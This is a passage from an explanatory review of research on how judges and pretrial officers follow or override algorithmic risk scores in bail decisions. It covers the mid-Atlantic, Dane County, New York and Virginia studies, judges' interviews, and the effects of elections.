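| 20 or fewer | 92.1% | 14.2% |
| Everyone | 100% | 14.7% |

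They joined the nine estimates with straight lines to get the algorithm's misconduct rate at each judge's release rate. Finally, they adjusted for luck, because a judge with only a few hundred cases can look good or bad by chance.

### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

On average, the misconduct rate among defendants released by judges was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the algorithm had chosen the same share of defendants to release. Angelova and colleagues estimate that this amounts to about 300 additional offenses a year. They also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random.

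A rough calculation from the override counts, which uses no fitted lines, supports the average result. Judges released 83% of defendants and the algorithm recommended releasing 84.5%, so the overrides hardly changed how many people got out. In effect, judges detained 3,784 people whom the algorithm would have released, and in their place released 3,142 others, about 29% of whom got into trouble.

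For the judges to match the algorithm, about 27% of the 3,784 people they detained against its advice would have had to get into trouble if released. The rate was only 14% among people whom judges released in line with the algorithm's advice. The judges could have been that good at spotting risky people with low scores, but it would have taken a lot of skill.

The claim about random choice is harder to believe. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would have gotten into trouble if everyone had been released, but 15.9% of released defendants actually did. Both figures can be right only if the detained defendants were safer than the released ones, with about 9% getting into trouble if released. If they had behaved like released defendants with the same recommendation, that rate would have been about 20%.

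 The margin of error on the 14.7% is about 2 points either way, which is only just wide enough to allow for the higher figure. (Releasing everyone would in any case lower only the rate. The number of people getting into trouble would rise by nearly 600 over the study period, because so many more would be free.)

### How far the result depends on the assumptions

Without the fitted lines, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0%, if every detained person would have gotten into trouble on release, to 98%, if none would have. Nearly all of the precision in the 90% estimate therefore comes from near-random assignment and the extrapolation.

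In a more cautious version, Angelova and colleagues extended each line only as far as the most lenient judge and made the best and worst possible assumptions about the remaining defendants. The share of judges doing worse than the algorithm was still between 87% and 90%. The range is narrow because, at the lower scores, at least one judge usually released everyone.

A harder problem is that the lines don't separate leniency from skill. Judges who released more people didn't have higher misconduct rates, which suggests that the people stricter judges detained were no riskier than average. But the same pattern would appear if lenient judges were better at choosing whom to release, because their skill would hide the added risk. Skill can't help a judge who releases everyone, so the line would then underestimate misconduct at full release and make the algorithm look better than it is. Angelova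 and colleagues found good judges at all levels of leniency, which counts against this explanation, but they used the same lines to identify those judges.

Adjusting for luck raises the share of judges with higher misconduct rates than the algorithm from 76% to 90%. The average judge did worse than the algorithm, so the adjustment treats many of the good results as partly luck. It assumes that judges' true performance follows a bell curve, but another method without that assumption gives 92%.

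The researchers repeated the analysis for different outcomes and groups of defendants.

| Version of the analysis | Judges worse than the algorithm | Judges worse than random |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 90% | 69% |
| Curved lines instead of straight ones | 98% | 92% |
| No adjustment for shift and time | 97% | 41% |
| Missed court dates only | 76% | 20% |
| New arrests only | 89% | 84% |
| Felony charges only | 78% | 14% |
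| Defendants aged 25 or younger | 84% | 30% |
| Non-white defendants | 80% | 44% |

The share in the first column is fairly stable and never fell below 74% in any version with fitted lines. The second column varies so much that the claim about random choice needs qualification. In felony cases, where a wrong decision can do the most harm, most judges did better than random.

Judges don't seem to look bad merely because they care about something the study doesn't measure. The city's law lets them consider only the risk of misconduct, but a judge might worry much more about violence than about missed hearings. Even when Angelova and colleagues weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

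### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into two groups to study what set the better ones apart. They put a judge in the low-skill group if they estimated at least a 90% chance that the judge did worse than the algorithm, and in the high-skill group otherwise. The high-skill group has 19 of the 62 judges, but they estimate that only about six judges beat the algorithm, so some of the 19 probably didn't.

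The differences between judges reflect more than luck. A judge's performance in the earlier half of their cases helped predict their performance in the later half. But the estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to say with confidence which ones beat the algorithm.

High-skill judges didn't override the algorithm noticeably more or less often than low-skill judges. The two groups also didn't differ clearly in experience, sex, race, political party, or whether they had a law degree or had been prosecutors. They differed clearly only in whether they had worked in policing. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, and their pretrial misconduct rates relative to the algorithm were about 2.5 points worse than other judges'.

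High-skill and low-skill judges used the risk score in nearly the same way. They released similar shares of people at each score, and their release rates fell by similar amounts where the recommendation changed. They differed more in how they used the rest of the report. Among people with the same score and similar records, low-skill judges were 9 percentage points less likely to release someone with an out-of-state address, compared with 3 points for high-skill judges. High-skill judges gave more weight to a violent charge involving an adult. Angelova and colleagues say that the charge predicts misconduct and the address mostly doesn't, but they don't publish the supporting figures.

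Such habits explain only a small part of the gap. The researchers trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the information in the reports, then estimated how judges would have done if they had always decided as the model predicted. High-skill judges did better than they would have by following the model, and low-skill judges did worse. Low-skill judges trailed the algorithm by 3.5 points, and their predictable habits accounted for about 1 point of that. The other 2.5 points came from decisions that didn't fit their usual pattern, so these judges might have improved just by being more consistent.

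Low-skill judges were also about 10 percentage points more likely to set money bail for people with the same risk score. This could make their results worse even if they predicted risk well, because money bail releases risky people who can pay and keeps safe people who can't in jail.

High-skill judges more often ordered pretrial supervision, drug or alcohol treatment, or no contact with the victim. If these conditions prevented some misconduct, part of the judges' apparent advantage in prediction came from the conditions they set. The method can't separate the two effects because it assumes that release conditions don't affect behavior.

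Low-skill judges also seemed to overreact to alarming cases. Judges sometimes heard the case of a person arrested for homicide or another serious violent felony while on release, usually granted by a different judge. Over the next four shifts, low-skill judges released about 6 percentage points fewer of their other defendants, while high-skill judges hardly changed. The difference between the groups is only suggestive, but the drop across all judges is clear. That overall drop was 10 points for non-white defendants and less than 1 point for white defendants, and it faded within a few shifts.

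The researchers also surveyed 28 of the judges about what they consider when setting money bail. High-skill judges were more likely to stress mental health and a defendant's finances. The NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the study, highlights that low-skill judges appeared to place more importance on race. But that difference comes from two of the 17 low-skill judges who responded, compared with none of the 11 high-skill judges. Few judges would admit to considering race, so the survey is weak evidence either way.

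In the court records, about two-thirds of judges had a larger racial gap in release rates than the algorithm would have had, comparing white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to commit pretrial misconduct. Judges who predicted misconduct better tended to have smaller gaps, so the less accurate judges don't seem to have given up accuracy for fairness.

### Why Dane County's result was different

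The two studies differ in almost every part of the comparison.

| | Mid-Atlantic city | Dane County |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Developed and tested locally | PSA, with local rules for recommendations |
| Decision makers | 62 judges | Mostly one commissioner |
| Strict decision | Defendant stayed in jail | Commissioner required cash bail |
| Outcome | Missed court or new arrest after any release | Mainly new arrest on a signature bond |
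| Algorithm's cut-off | Moved to match each judge's release rate | The county's own cut-off |
| Missing outcomes | Estimated from other judges' cases | Left as a range |

The cut-off is the most important difference, because Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the commissioners with a rule that was stricter than they were.

In the mid-Atlantic city, the algorithm's own cut-off, used unchanged, would have released close to the same share of defendants as the judges did on average. The misconduct rate would have been 13.8%, compared with 15.9% under the judges. Matching release rates was essential for evaluating individual judges, because they released from about 70% to more than 95% of defendants, but it doesn't explain why the algorithm did better on average.

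The algorithm may also have been harder to beat in the mid-Atlantic city. The city had tested its tool on local defendants, while the PSA's failure-to-appear score predicted missed court dates only modestly in Dane County. Dane County's commissioners also had more chances to learn something the score had missed, because they heard from lawyers on both sides, while the mid-Atlantic judges mostly worked from the report.

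If one judge in ten can beat a good algorithm, the commissioner who heard most of Dane County's cases could have been one of those who can, and another county using the same tool could have gotten the opposite result.

A court might ask whether seeing a risk score improves judges' decisions and whether the algorithm does better than the judges, but neither study answers both questions. The mid-Atlantic judges saw the score in every case, so their records can't show whether they would have done even worse without it. The Dane County trial could test the effect of seeing the score, but it left open whether the PSA or the commissioners predicted better.

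### Judges' predictions in New York City

Two studies of New York City also compare judges with algorithms, but they test judges' predictions rather than their overrides. The researchers built their models from past court records, so the judges had not seen the models' results when they made their decisions.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared the city's judges as a group with a machine-learning model. Angelova and colleagues cite the study as influential evidence that an algorithm can substantially outperform a judge working alone. In an earlier version, Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model to predict the judges' decisions and concluded that judges respond to "noise" as if it were useful information. The inconsistent decisions of the low-skill judges in the mid-Atlantic city fit that description.

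Angelova and colleagues built the same kind of model for the mid-Atlantic city, using the same information as the city's simple points system. It lowered the misconduct rate by only 0.4 percentage points more than the points system did, so most of the benefit of following an algorithm there would have come from applying a simple rule consistently.

A judge who disagrees with a model may have different aims or have information the model lacks. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, developed a test that allows for both. It checks whether judges rank groups of defendants in the wrong order. Courthouse News reports that the study covers 758,027 decisions.

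Suppose a judge releases some people who have recently missed court, and 40% of them miss court again. She detains other people of the same race with cleaner records. Other judges' decisions show that at most 30% of the people she detained would have missed court. She could have had fewer missed hearings, with the same number of people in jail, by releasing some of the second group in place of some of the first. Her private information can't justify her choices, because the 30% limit holds whatever she knew. The test does assume that she has no reason other than risk to treat the two groups differently.

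By this test, at least 20% of New York's judges made systematic mistakes in predicting who would miss court. That is much lower than the mid-Atlantic city's 90%, partly because it is a minimum that includes only judges whose decisions can't be explained by any aims or private information the test allows. Angelova and colleagues instead count every judge whose estimated misconduct rate is higher than the algorithm's.

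In the 2022 version of the study, Rambachan found that the mistakes mostly involved people at the extremes of predicted risk. Judges treated clearly low-risk and high-risk defendants too much alike. For the judges who made these mistakes, letting an algorithm decide only the cases at those extremes did at least as well as the existing system under every weighting of missed hearings against detention that he considered. Letting it decide all their cases did worse under some weightings.

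## What judges say about departing, and what pushes them to follow

Judges who explain why they depart from risk scores often point to something the score leaves out, such as a gun or a frightened victim. Court records suggest judges also give extra weight to convictions and missed court dates that the score already counts. Elections and press coverage seem to push judges to be stricter, which makes them more likely to follow advice to detain and less likely to follow advice to release.

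### The reasons judges give

For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2024), Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts, 44% of those who handled bail hearings there. The interviews took place between July 2022 and July 2023 and lasted 52 minutes on average. Esthappan also watched 50 hours of hearings in one of the courts, in a Midwestern county.

Most of these judges used the scores in some cases and set them aside in others. One said the scores helped mainly when they were very high or very low. Another said he looked for the reasons behind a high score before deciding whether to agree with it, but went straight to the number when he had rushed into court unprepared. If that habit is common, judges rely on the scores most when they have little chance of noticing a mistake in them.

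A judge whom Esthappan calls Garcia described a 62-year-old man charged with possessing 0.1 gram of crack. His score was high because of a long criminal history, and pretrial staff wanted the strictest release conditions or electronic monitoring, but she refused. She also complained that scores don't account for weapons, especially extended magazines, which hold more ammunition than normal. Several months later, Esthappan watched her order detention for a defendant accused of carrying an extended magazine. She interrupted the public defender, who was arguing that the man had a low score. This research rarely includes both a judge's stated reason and a decision that matches it.

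Another judge recommended following the assessment for people a judge would release anyway, and otherwise being ready to depart from it. A judge who did this would agree with many release recommendations without relying on any of them.

Judges also used scores to defend decisions in public. One said that when a victim wanted a defendant jailed, he sometimes cited the score and the statute to justify a milder decision. In the hearings Esthappan watched, judges usually began by saying that a validated risk assessment guided their decisions. When they departed from it, they said "despite the [risk score]" and gave a brief reason.

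Esthappan concludes that judges invoked scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. The interviews are better evidence that judges used scores selectively than that they did so to be punitive. The judge with the unhappy victim used a score to support leniency, and so did the judge who told Esthappan to trust the assessment for people the judge meant to release.

DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues (2021), in *The Intuitive-Override Model*, interviewed judges in three cities that had adopted the PSA early, with populations of about 1 million, 500,000 and 250,000. The article doesn't give the number of judges. The "override" in the title refers to judges overriding their own intuition, not the PSA score. In the psychological model the article borrows, a judge first reaches an intuitive decision and then overrides it by thinking more carefully, a step the PSA is supposed to prompt. The researchers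 used the model to interpret the interviews and didn't test it.

The interviews give little sign that the PSA worked this way for confident judges. Those who liked it most tended to treat it as confirming a decision they had already made, and they recommended it for younger colleagues. In the mid-Atlantic city, more experienced judges weren't clearly better at overriding the algorithm, so their confidence may be misplaced. One judge struggled with the idea of releasing someone charged with felony burglary, even though data from a million cases suggested it was safe.

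When these judges described departing from the PSA, they mentioned weapons, mental illness and domestic violence cases in which the victim was afraid. One judge wanted to be more lenient than the PSA with people who kept coming back on public nuisance charges. Their missed court dates gave them very high scores, but she thought detaining them was counterproductive.

Another judge guessed that judges are right 50% of the time, the tool 60%, and the two together 80%. The mid-Atlantic evidence counts against the 80% figure, because most judges there had the score and still did worse than the score alone.

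The models in earlier sections assume that a judge estimates a risk and compares it with a threshold. New York City's judges instead describe weighing reasons for and against release, according to the behavioral research organization ideas42 (2021). When asked how likely a person's return to court should be to justify release on recognizance, one judge answered, "I have never thought about it that way." A judge can still behave as if she had a threshold, but if she doesn't think in probabilities, she may have trouble using a tool built on them.

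### Overrides by pretrial officers

Some departures happen before a judge sees the recommendation. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people who work in the pretrial system, starting with 26 supervisors and data analysts in 11 states. She then interviewed 48 people in Virginia, mostly pretrial officers and supervisors but also 16 public defenders and one judge, and visited eight jurisdictions. This part of her research concerns bail, while the better-known Virginia studies concern sentencing.

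Virginia's officers may formally override the tool's recommendation if they write a short justification. One officer never did, believing that the tool works best when nobody interferes with it. Others gave Riley several reasons:

- An officer recommended jail for a homeless daily heroin user because she expected the person to end up dead or arrested again.
- When someone with no criminal record faced an arson charge, another officer wanted a detailed release plan, because there was no history to go on.
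- In child sex cases, one officer opposed release because of "the optics of the charge", although the defendants often had no record.
- In rape cases, an officer feared that pretrial services would take the blame for a new offense, and preferred to recommend against release and "let the judge override me".

The last plan depends on judges' willingness to override. In Virginia's trial of the Praxis, the grid that turns scores into recommendations, judges granted release without payment in only 4% of the cases where officers had recommended against it. The officers may have been right about many of those people. But if an officer opposes release to avoid blame and the judge follows the officer for the same reason, a defendant the tool recommended releasing can stay in jail even though no one concluded that he was dangerous. The court's record would still show that the judge followed the recommendation,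 as it did in the southeastern county when staff added advice to detain.

Officers can change the recommendation less openly by changing what goes into the score. Two officers in the same Virginia agency told Riley they used different rules for counting someone as employed. One required 20 hours of work a week and the other required 30, so a man who worked 25 hours would get a better score from the first. A third officer said they would "play with" the answers about employment and drug abuse when a defendant was close to a release recommendation, to see whether the advice changed, and sometimes kept the new answers.

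Jail staff also have some influence, because Virginia's tool requires an interview. Officers in one jurisdiction suspected that jail staff avoided the work of arranging interviews by reporting that defendants had declined them. A public defender said that courts then held the missing score against the defendant.

Riley sorts these behaviors by whether rules or conventions govern them, whether they leave a record, who can see them, and whether they break an explicit rule. She doesn't sort them by motive, because the same motive can lead to opposite decisions. Of two officers worried about a defendant's addiction, one might recommend jail and the other release with counseling.

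Virginia's guidelines tell officers not to override more than 15% of recommendations. In the 2013–14 trial of the Praxis grid, trained officers had departed from it in 20% of cases. Some officers get around the limit by leaving the recommendation unchanged and describing aggravating or mitigating circumstances to the court. This lowers the official override rate, but the judge still learns what the officer thinks.

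### Comparing the reasons with the records

The table gathers some of the reasons from both sets of interviews and from Riley's.

| Reason for departing | Given by | Direction | Does the score already count it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun with an extended magazine | Judge | Stricter | No |
| Trivial charge but a long record | Judge | Milder | It counts the record |
| Repeated nuisance charges and missed court dates | Judge | Milder | It counts the missed dates |
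| Daily heroin use and no home | Officer | Stricter | Partly, in Virginia |
| Serious charge and no record | Officer | Release only with a plan | It counts the lack of a record |
| Public reaction to a child sex charge | Officer | Stricter | No |

Several of these reasons concern something other than the score's accuracy. The officer who feared a fatal overdose was trying to prevent something the tool doesn't predict, and the officer who worried about optics wasn't predicting misconduct. Grading such overrides by missed court dates and arrests can show how much misconduct or unnecessary detention they led to, but not whether the person who made them misjudged the risk.

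Mental illness is one reason for departing that researchers have been able to check. Policy Research Associates, in a study of pretrial assessment practices, reports that the instruments predict misconduct equally well whether or not a person has a mental health or substance use disorder. It advises judges and staff not to override results on those grounds. That advice is sound if people with the same score are equally likely to commit misconduct, with or without a disorder. But a score could rank people with a disorder as accurately as it ranks everyone else and still underestimate the risk for that whole group. And in the mid-Atlantic survey, the judges who predicted misconduct better were more likely to stress mental health. They may have used the information well, for example by ordering treatment instead of detention.

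Anwar and colleagues found that judges who deviate from a recommendation often do so because they penalize criminal history and the seriousness of the charge more than the tool does. Goh and colleagues found much the same in New York. Judges seldom mention this pattern in interviews.

The shoplifter from earlier, for example, had a PSA score of 4 for missing court, and 2 of the 4 points behind it came from the court date he missed last year. A judge who sees the 4 and then becomes stricter because the same sheet lists the missed date has counted that date twice. She might have a good reason, such as believing that the PSA gives missed dates too little weight. But she might also sincerely tell an interviewer that she considers the score and then the person's history, without realizing that the score is partly based on that history.

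Interviews can reveal reasons that no court record contains, but they are a poor way to find out how common those reasons are or whether they changed a decision. Judges may remember the cases they thought hard about better than the ones they decided quickly, and those who agree to be interviewed may be unusually interested in the tool. Esthappan acknowledges that self-reports don't systematically capture how the judges' habits affect who gets released.

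Surveys cover more judges but have a similar weakness. Esthappan cites a 2019 national survey in which 63% of judges said they always or often agreed with risk scores, and 79% said they always or often decided in line with the recommendations. A judge who rejects a third of the recommendations can truthfully say she "often" follows them, and she might have made the same decisions without seeing them. In a laboratory experiment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, people who received an algorithm's advice changed their predictions in only 7% of cases.

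Some judges depart from a recommendation without considering it. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 judges and officials about a risk tool for sentencing in Pennsylvania and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored it. She blames organizational causes more than distrust of algorithms, since even strong supporters of risk assessment criticized this tool. One such cause was that counties had different customs for preparing the reports judges read before sentencing. A bail court with a low adherence rate should perhaps first check whether judges receive the recommendations in time, and only then try to persuade them to follow the recommendations.

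### Elections and public scrutiny

Judges told Esthappan that they feared the public reaction to a release that went wrong. Those in the Southern county talked about a rule, named after the local newspaper, against making a decision today that would be in the paper tomorrow. They saw no similar danger in detaining someone harmless. Albright's explanation of the Kentucky results depends on this imbalance.

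Judges in the Southern and Western counties had to stand for reelection, but doubts about how the public would see the scores seemed greater in the Northwestern and Midwestern counties, where bail reform had become a political issue. Publicity may therefore matter as much as having to face reelection.

*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, the election study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, provides evidence from judges' decisions instead of interviews. It uses difference-in-differences, as Albright did in Kentucky, and compares, for each quarter before and after the vote, 17 judges who faced reelection in 2017 with 38 who didn't. The two groups had similar defendants, and the algorithm recommended detention for 20% of the defendants in each group.

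Just before the vote, the judges facing it briefly became much more likely to follow advice to detain. They used the same algorithm throughout, so the change is hard to explain by anything they had learned about its accuracy.

Whether this counts as better use of the algorithm depends on whom they detained. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found little change in pretrial misconduct and conclude that this kind of scrutiny won't make judges use algorithms more effectively. The result is weaker evidence than it seems, because even if the judges had chosen well, the drop in misconduct would have been hard to detect. According to the study's online appendix, the 17 judges handled 9,513 cases in 33 months, or about 865 a quarter, of which about 170 came with advice to detain. If they had detained 35 more of those 170 people before the election, and 30% of the 35 would otherwise have committed misconduct,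 that would have prevented about 10 incidents and lowered the misconduct rate by about 1 percentage point. With 865 cases, the margin of error is more than 2 points.

The election result is better read as a sign that political pressure makes judges stricter, which can raise or lower how often they follow the algorithm. On average across all 55 judges, the algorithm recommended releasing 80 of every 100 defendants, and judges released 70 of those 80. It recommended detaining the other 20, and judges detained 7 of them. Judges therefore followed the advice in 77 cases. Detaining more of the 20 would raise that number, while detaining more of the 80 would lower it.

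| Change under pressure | Decisions that match the advice |
|---|---|
| No change | 77 |
| Detain five more people with advice to detain | 82 |
| Detain five more people with advice to release | 72 |

In both of the lower rows, the judge has become stricter by the same amount.

### How judges get and keep their jobs

In the 2018 brief *Roadblock to Reform*, Stevenson and Doleac argue that the way states select judges makes reform difficult, because judges who want another term have a reason to avoid looking soft on crime. Twenty-nine states elect their trial judges, two have the legislature appoint them, and most of these judges must regularly seek another term.

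Kentucky's voters elect circuit judges in nonpartisan elections, while Virginia's legislature appoints and reappoints them. Both states' judges serve eight-year terms. The median judge followed lenient advice 37% of the time in Kentucky and about 40% of the time in Virginia, where the advice concerned alternative sentences instead of bail.

These figures fit the argument that judges who need political support resist lenient advice, but they don't test it. Both states expose judges to politics, so comparing them can't show what would happen without that exposure. Even a large difference between them would have been hard to interpret, because jailing a convicted thief is a different decision from setting bail.

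For contrast, Stevenson and Doleac point to New Jersey, where the governor appoints judges and the jail population fell sharply after bail reform. They note that both governors of that period supported the reform. But New Jersey also adopted a comprehensive new bail law, which could have reduced the jail population regardless of who appointed the judges.

The variation within each state is a larger problem for the argument. Kentucky's judges all worked under the same state rules but differed widely in how often they followed the advice. In Virginia, the rate ranged from around 20% to almost 70%. Local politics could account for part of this, since a judge in a liberal city faces different voters from one in a conservative county. But changing how a state selects its judges would probably leave much of the variation in place.

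Stevenson and Doleac also expect a recommendation to protect judges from political blame for leniency. This makes the effect of politics harder to predict, because fear of voters could lead a judge to either reject or welcome advice to release.

### Judges who follow advice to release more often

In a study for the research organization RAND, Anwar and colleagues used the wide differences between judges described earlier to examine what happens when judges follow release recommendations more often. Judges who followed the recommendations more had smaller racial disparities in detention. The researchers conclude that if judges who seldom follow the recommendations did so more often, courts could release more people and reduce racial disparities without affecting public safety.

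However, high adherence in this study is hard to distinguish from leniency, because a judge who released everyone without reading the assessment would follow every release recommendation. The results therefore support releasing more of the people the tool rates as safe, but they don't show that judges who pay closer attention to the tool make better decisions.

Anwar and colleagues report the same recidivism rate for defendants assigned to judges with high adherence and those assigned to judges with low adherence, counting everyone assigned and not just those released. This is surprising because the judges with high adherence released many more people. Suppose two judges each see 100 defendants with advice to release, and one releases 25 while the other releases 80. If 15% of the people they release are rearrested before trial, the first judge's group will have about 4 rearrests and the second's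 about 12.

One explanation is that detention mostly delays crime. If researchers count arrests over a long enough period, people who were detained until their cases ended will also have had time to offend. Detention could even increase later crime by making people lose their jobs or homes. The other explanation is that the lenient judges had safer defendants, either by chance or because they worked in different places.

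The smaller racial disparities may be partly due to high release rates, which limit how large the gap can be. A judge who releases 95% of white defendants and 90% of Black defendants has a gap of 5 points, and can't have a much larger one without releasing far fewer people of one race. Judges who release about half of defendants can have a much larger gap. Disparities should therefore shrink if nearly every judge starts releasing nearly everyone recommended for release, but they may grow before then. They grew in Kentucky, where judges who saw mostly white defendants responded more to the advice than other judges did.

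### Whether higher adherence is a good goal

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) gives several reasons to let judges override algorithms. A judge who always followed the recommendations would repeat every mistake in the data behind them, and a case may involve unusual facts or relevant information that the algorithm lacks. The paper also says that people may consider an individual decision by a human more legitimate, even if a rule would be about as accurate.

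The 22-year-old version of the shoplifter had 7 points for new crime, which gave him a score of 5 and a recommendation of cash bail in Dane County. If he missed court last year only because he was in another county's jail that day, and the clerk recorded it as an ordinary missed date, then a correct record would give him 6 points, a score of 4 and a recommendation of a signature bond. A commissioner who learns this from the defense lawyer and orders a signature bond overrides the printed recommendation, but he does what the rules would have recommended with the correct record.

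Some overrides also reflect skill. The more skilled judges whom Angelova and colleagues identified in the mid-Atlantic city overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, so a court couldn't have identified them by ranking its judges on how often they followed it.

The effect of an adherence target depends on which overrides judges give up to meet it. Suppose a judge overrides 20 recommendations, 12 of them wrongly, and the court tells her to halve her overrides. If she drops ten at random, she will on average drop six wrong ones and four right ones, and so make two fewer mistakes. If she can tell which ones are doubtful, she might make up to ten fewer mistakes. But if she drops the ones she could be blamed for, she will give up her lenient overrides and keep her harsh ones, whether or not they are right. And if judges respond as some of Virginia's pretrial officers did, the target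 will mainly change what they write down.

It would make more sense to set separate goals for recommendations to release and recommendations to detain. Anwar and colleagues' results are a reason to encourage judges to follow more recommendations to release. The results don't cover recommendations to detain, and the election study found no clear benefit when judges followed more of those.

DeMichele and colleagues propose that researchers regularly show judges how accurate the tool and their own decisions have been, which the judges they interviewed wanted. This could help, but ordinary feedback would be one-sided. A monthly list of a judge's known mistakes would include only people she had released, so she would probably become stricter. A court with several judges and similar caseloads could also show her how many people her colleagues released and how often all of their defendants, detained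 or not, were rearrested. A strict judge might learn that a colleague released twice as many people and that his defendants were rearrested no more often than hers.
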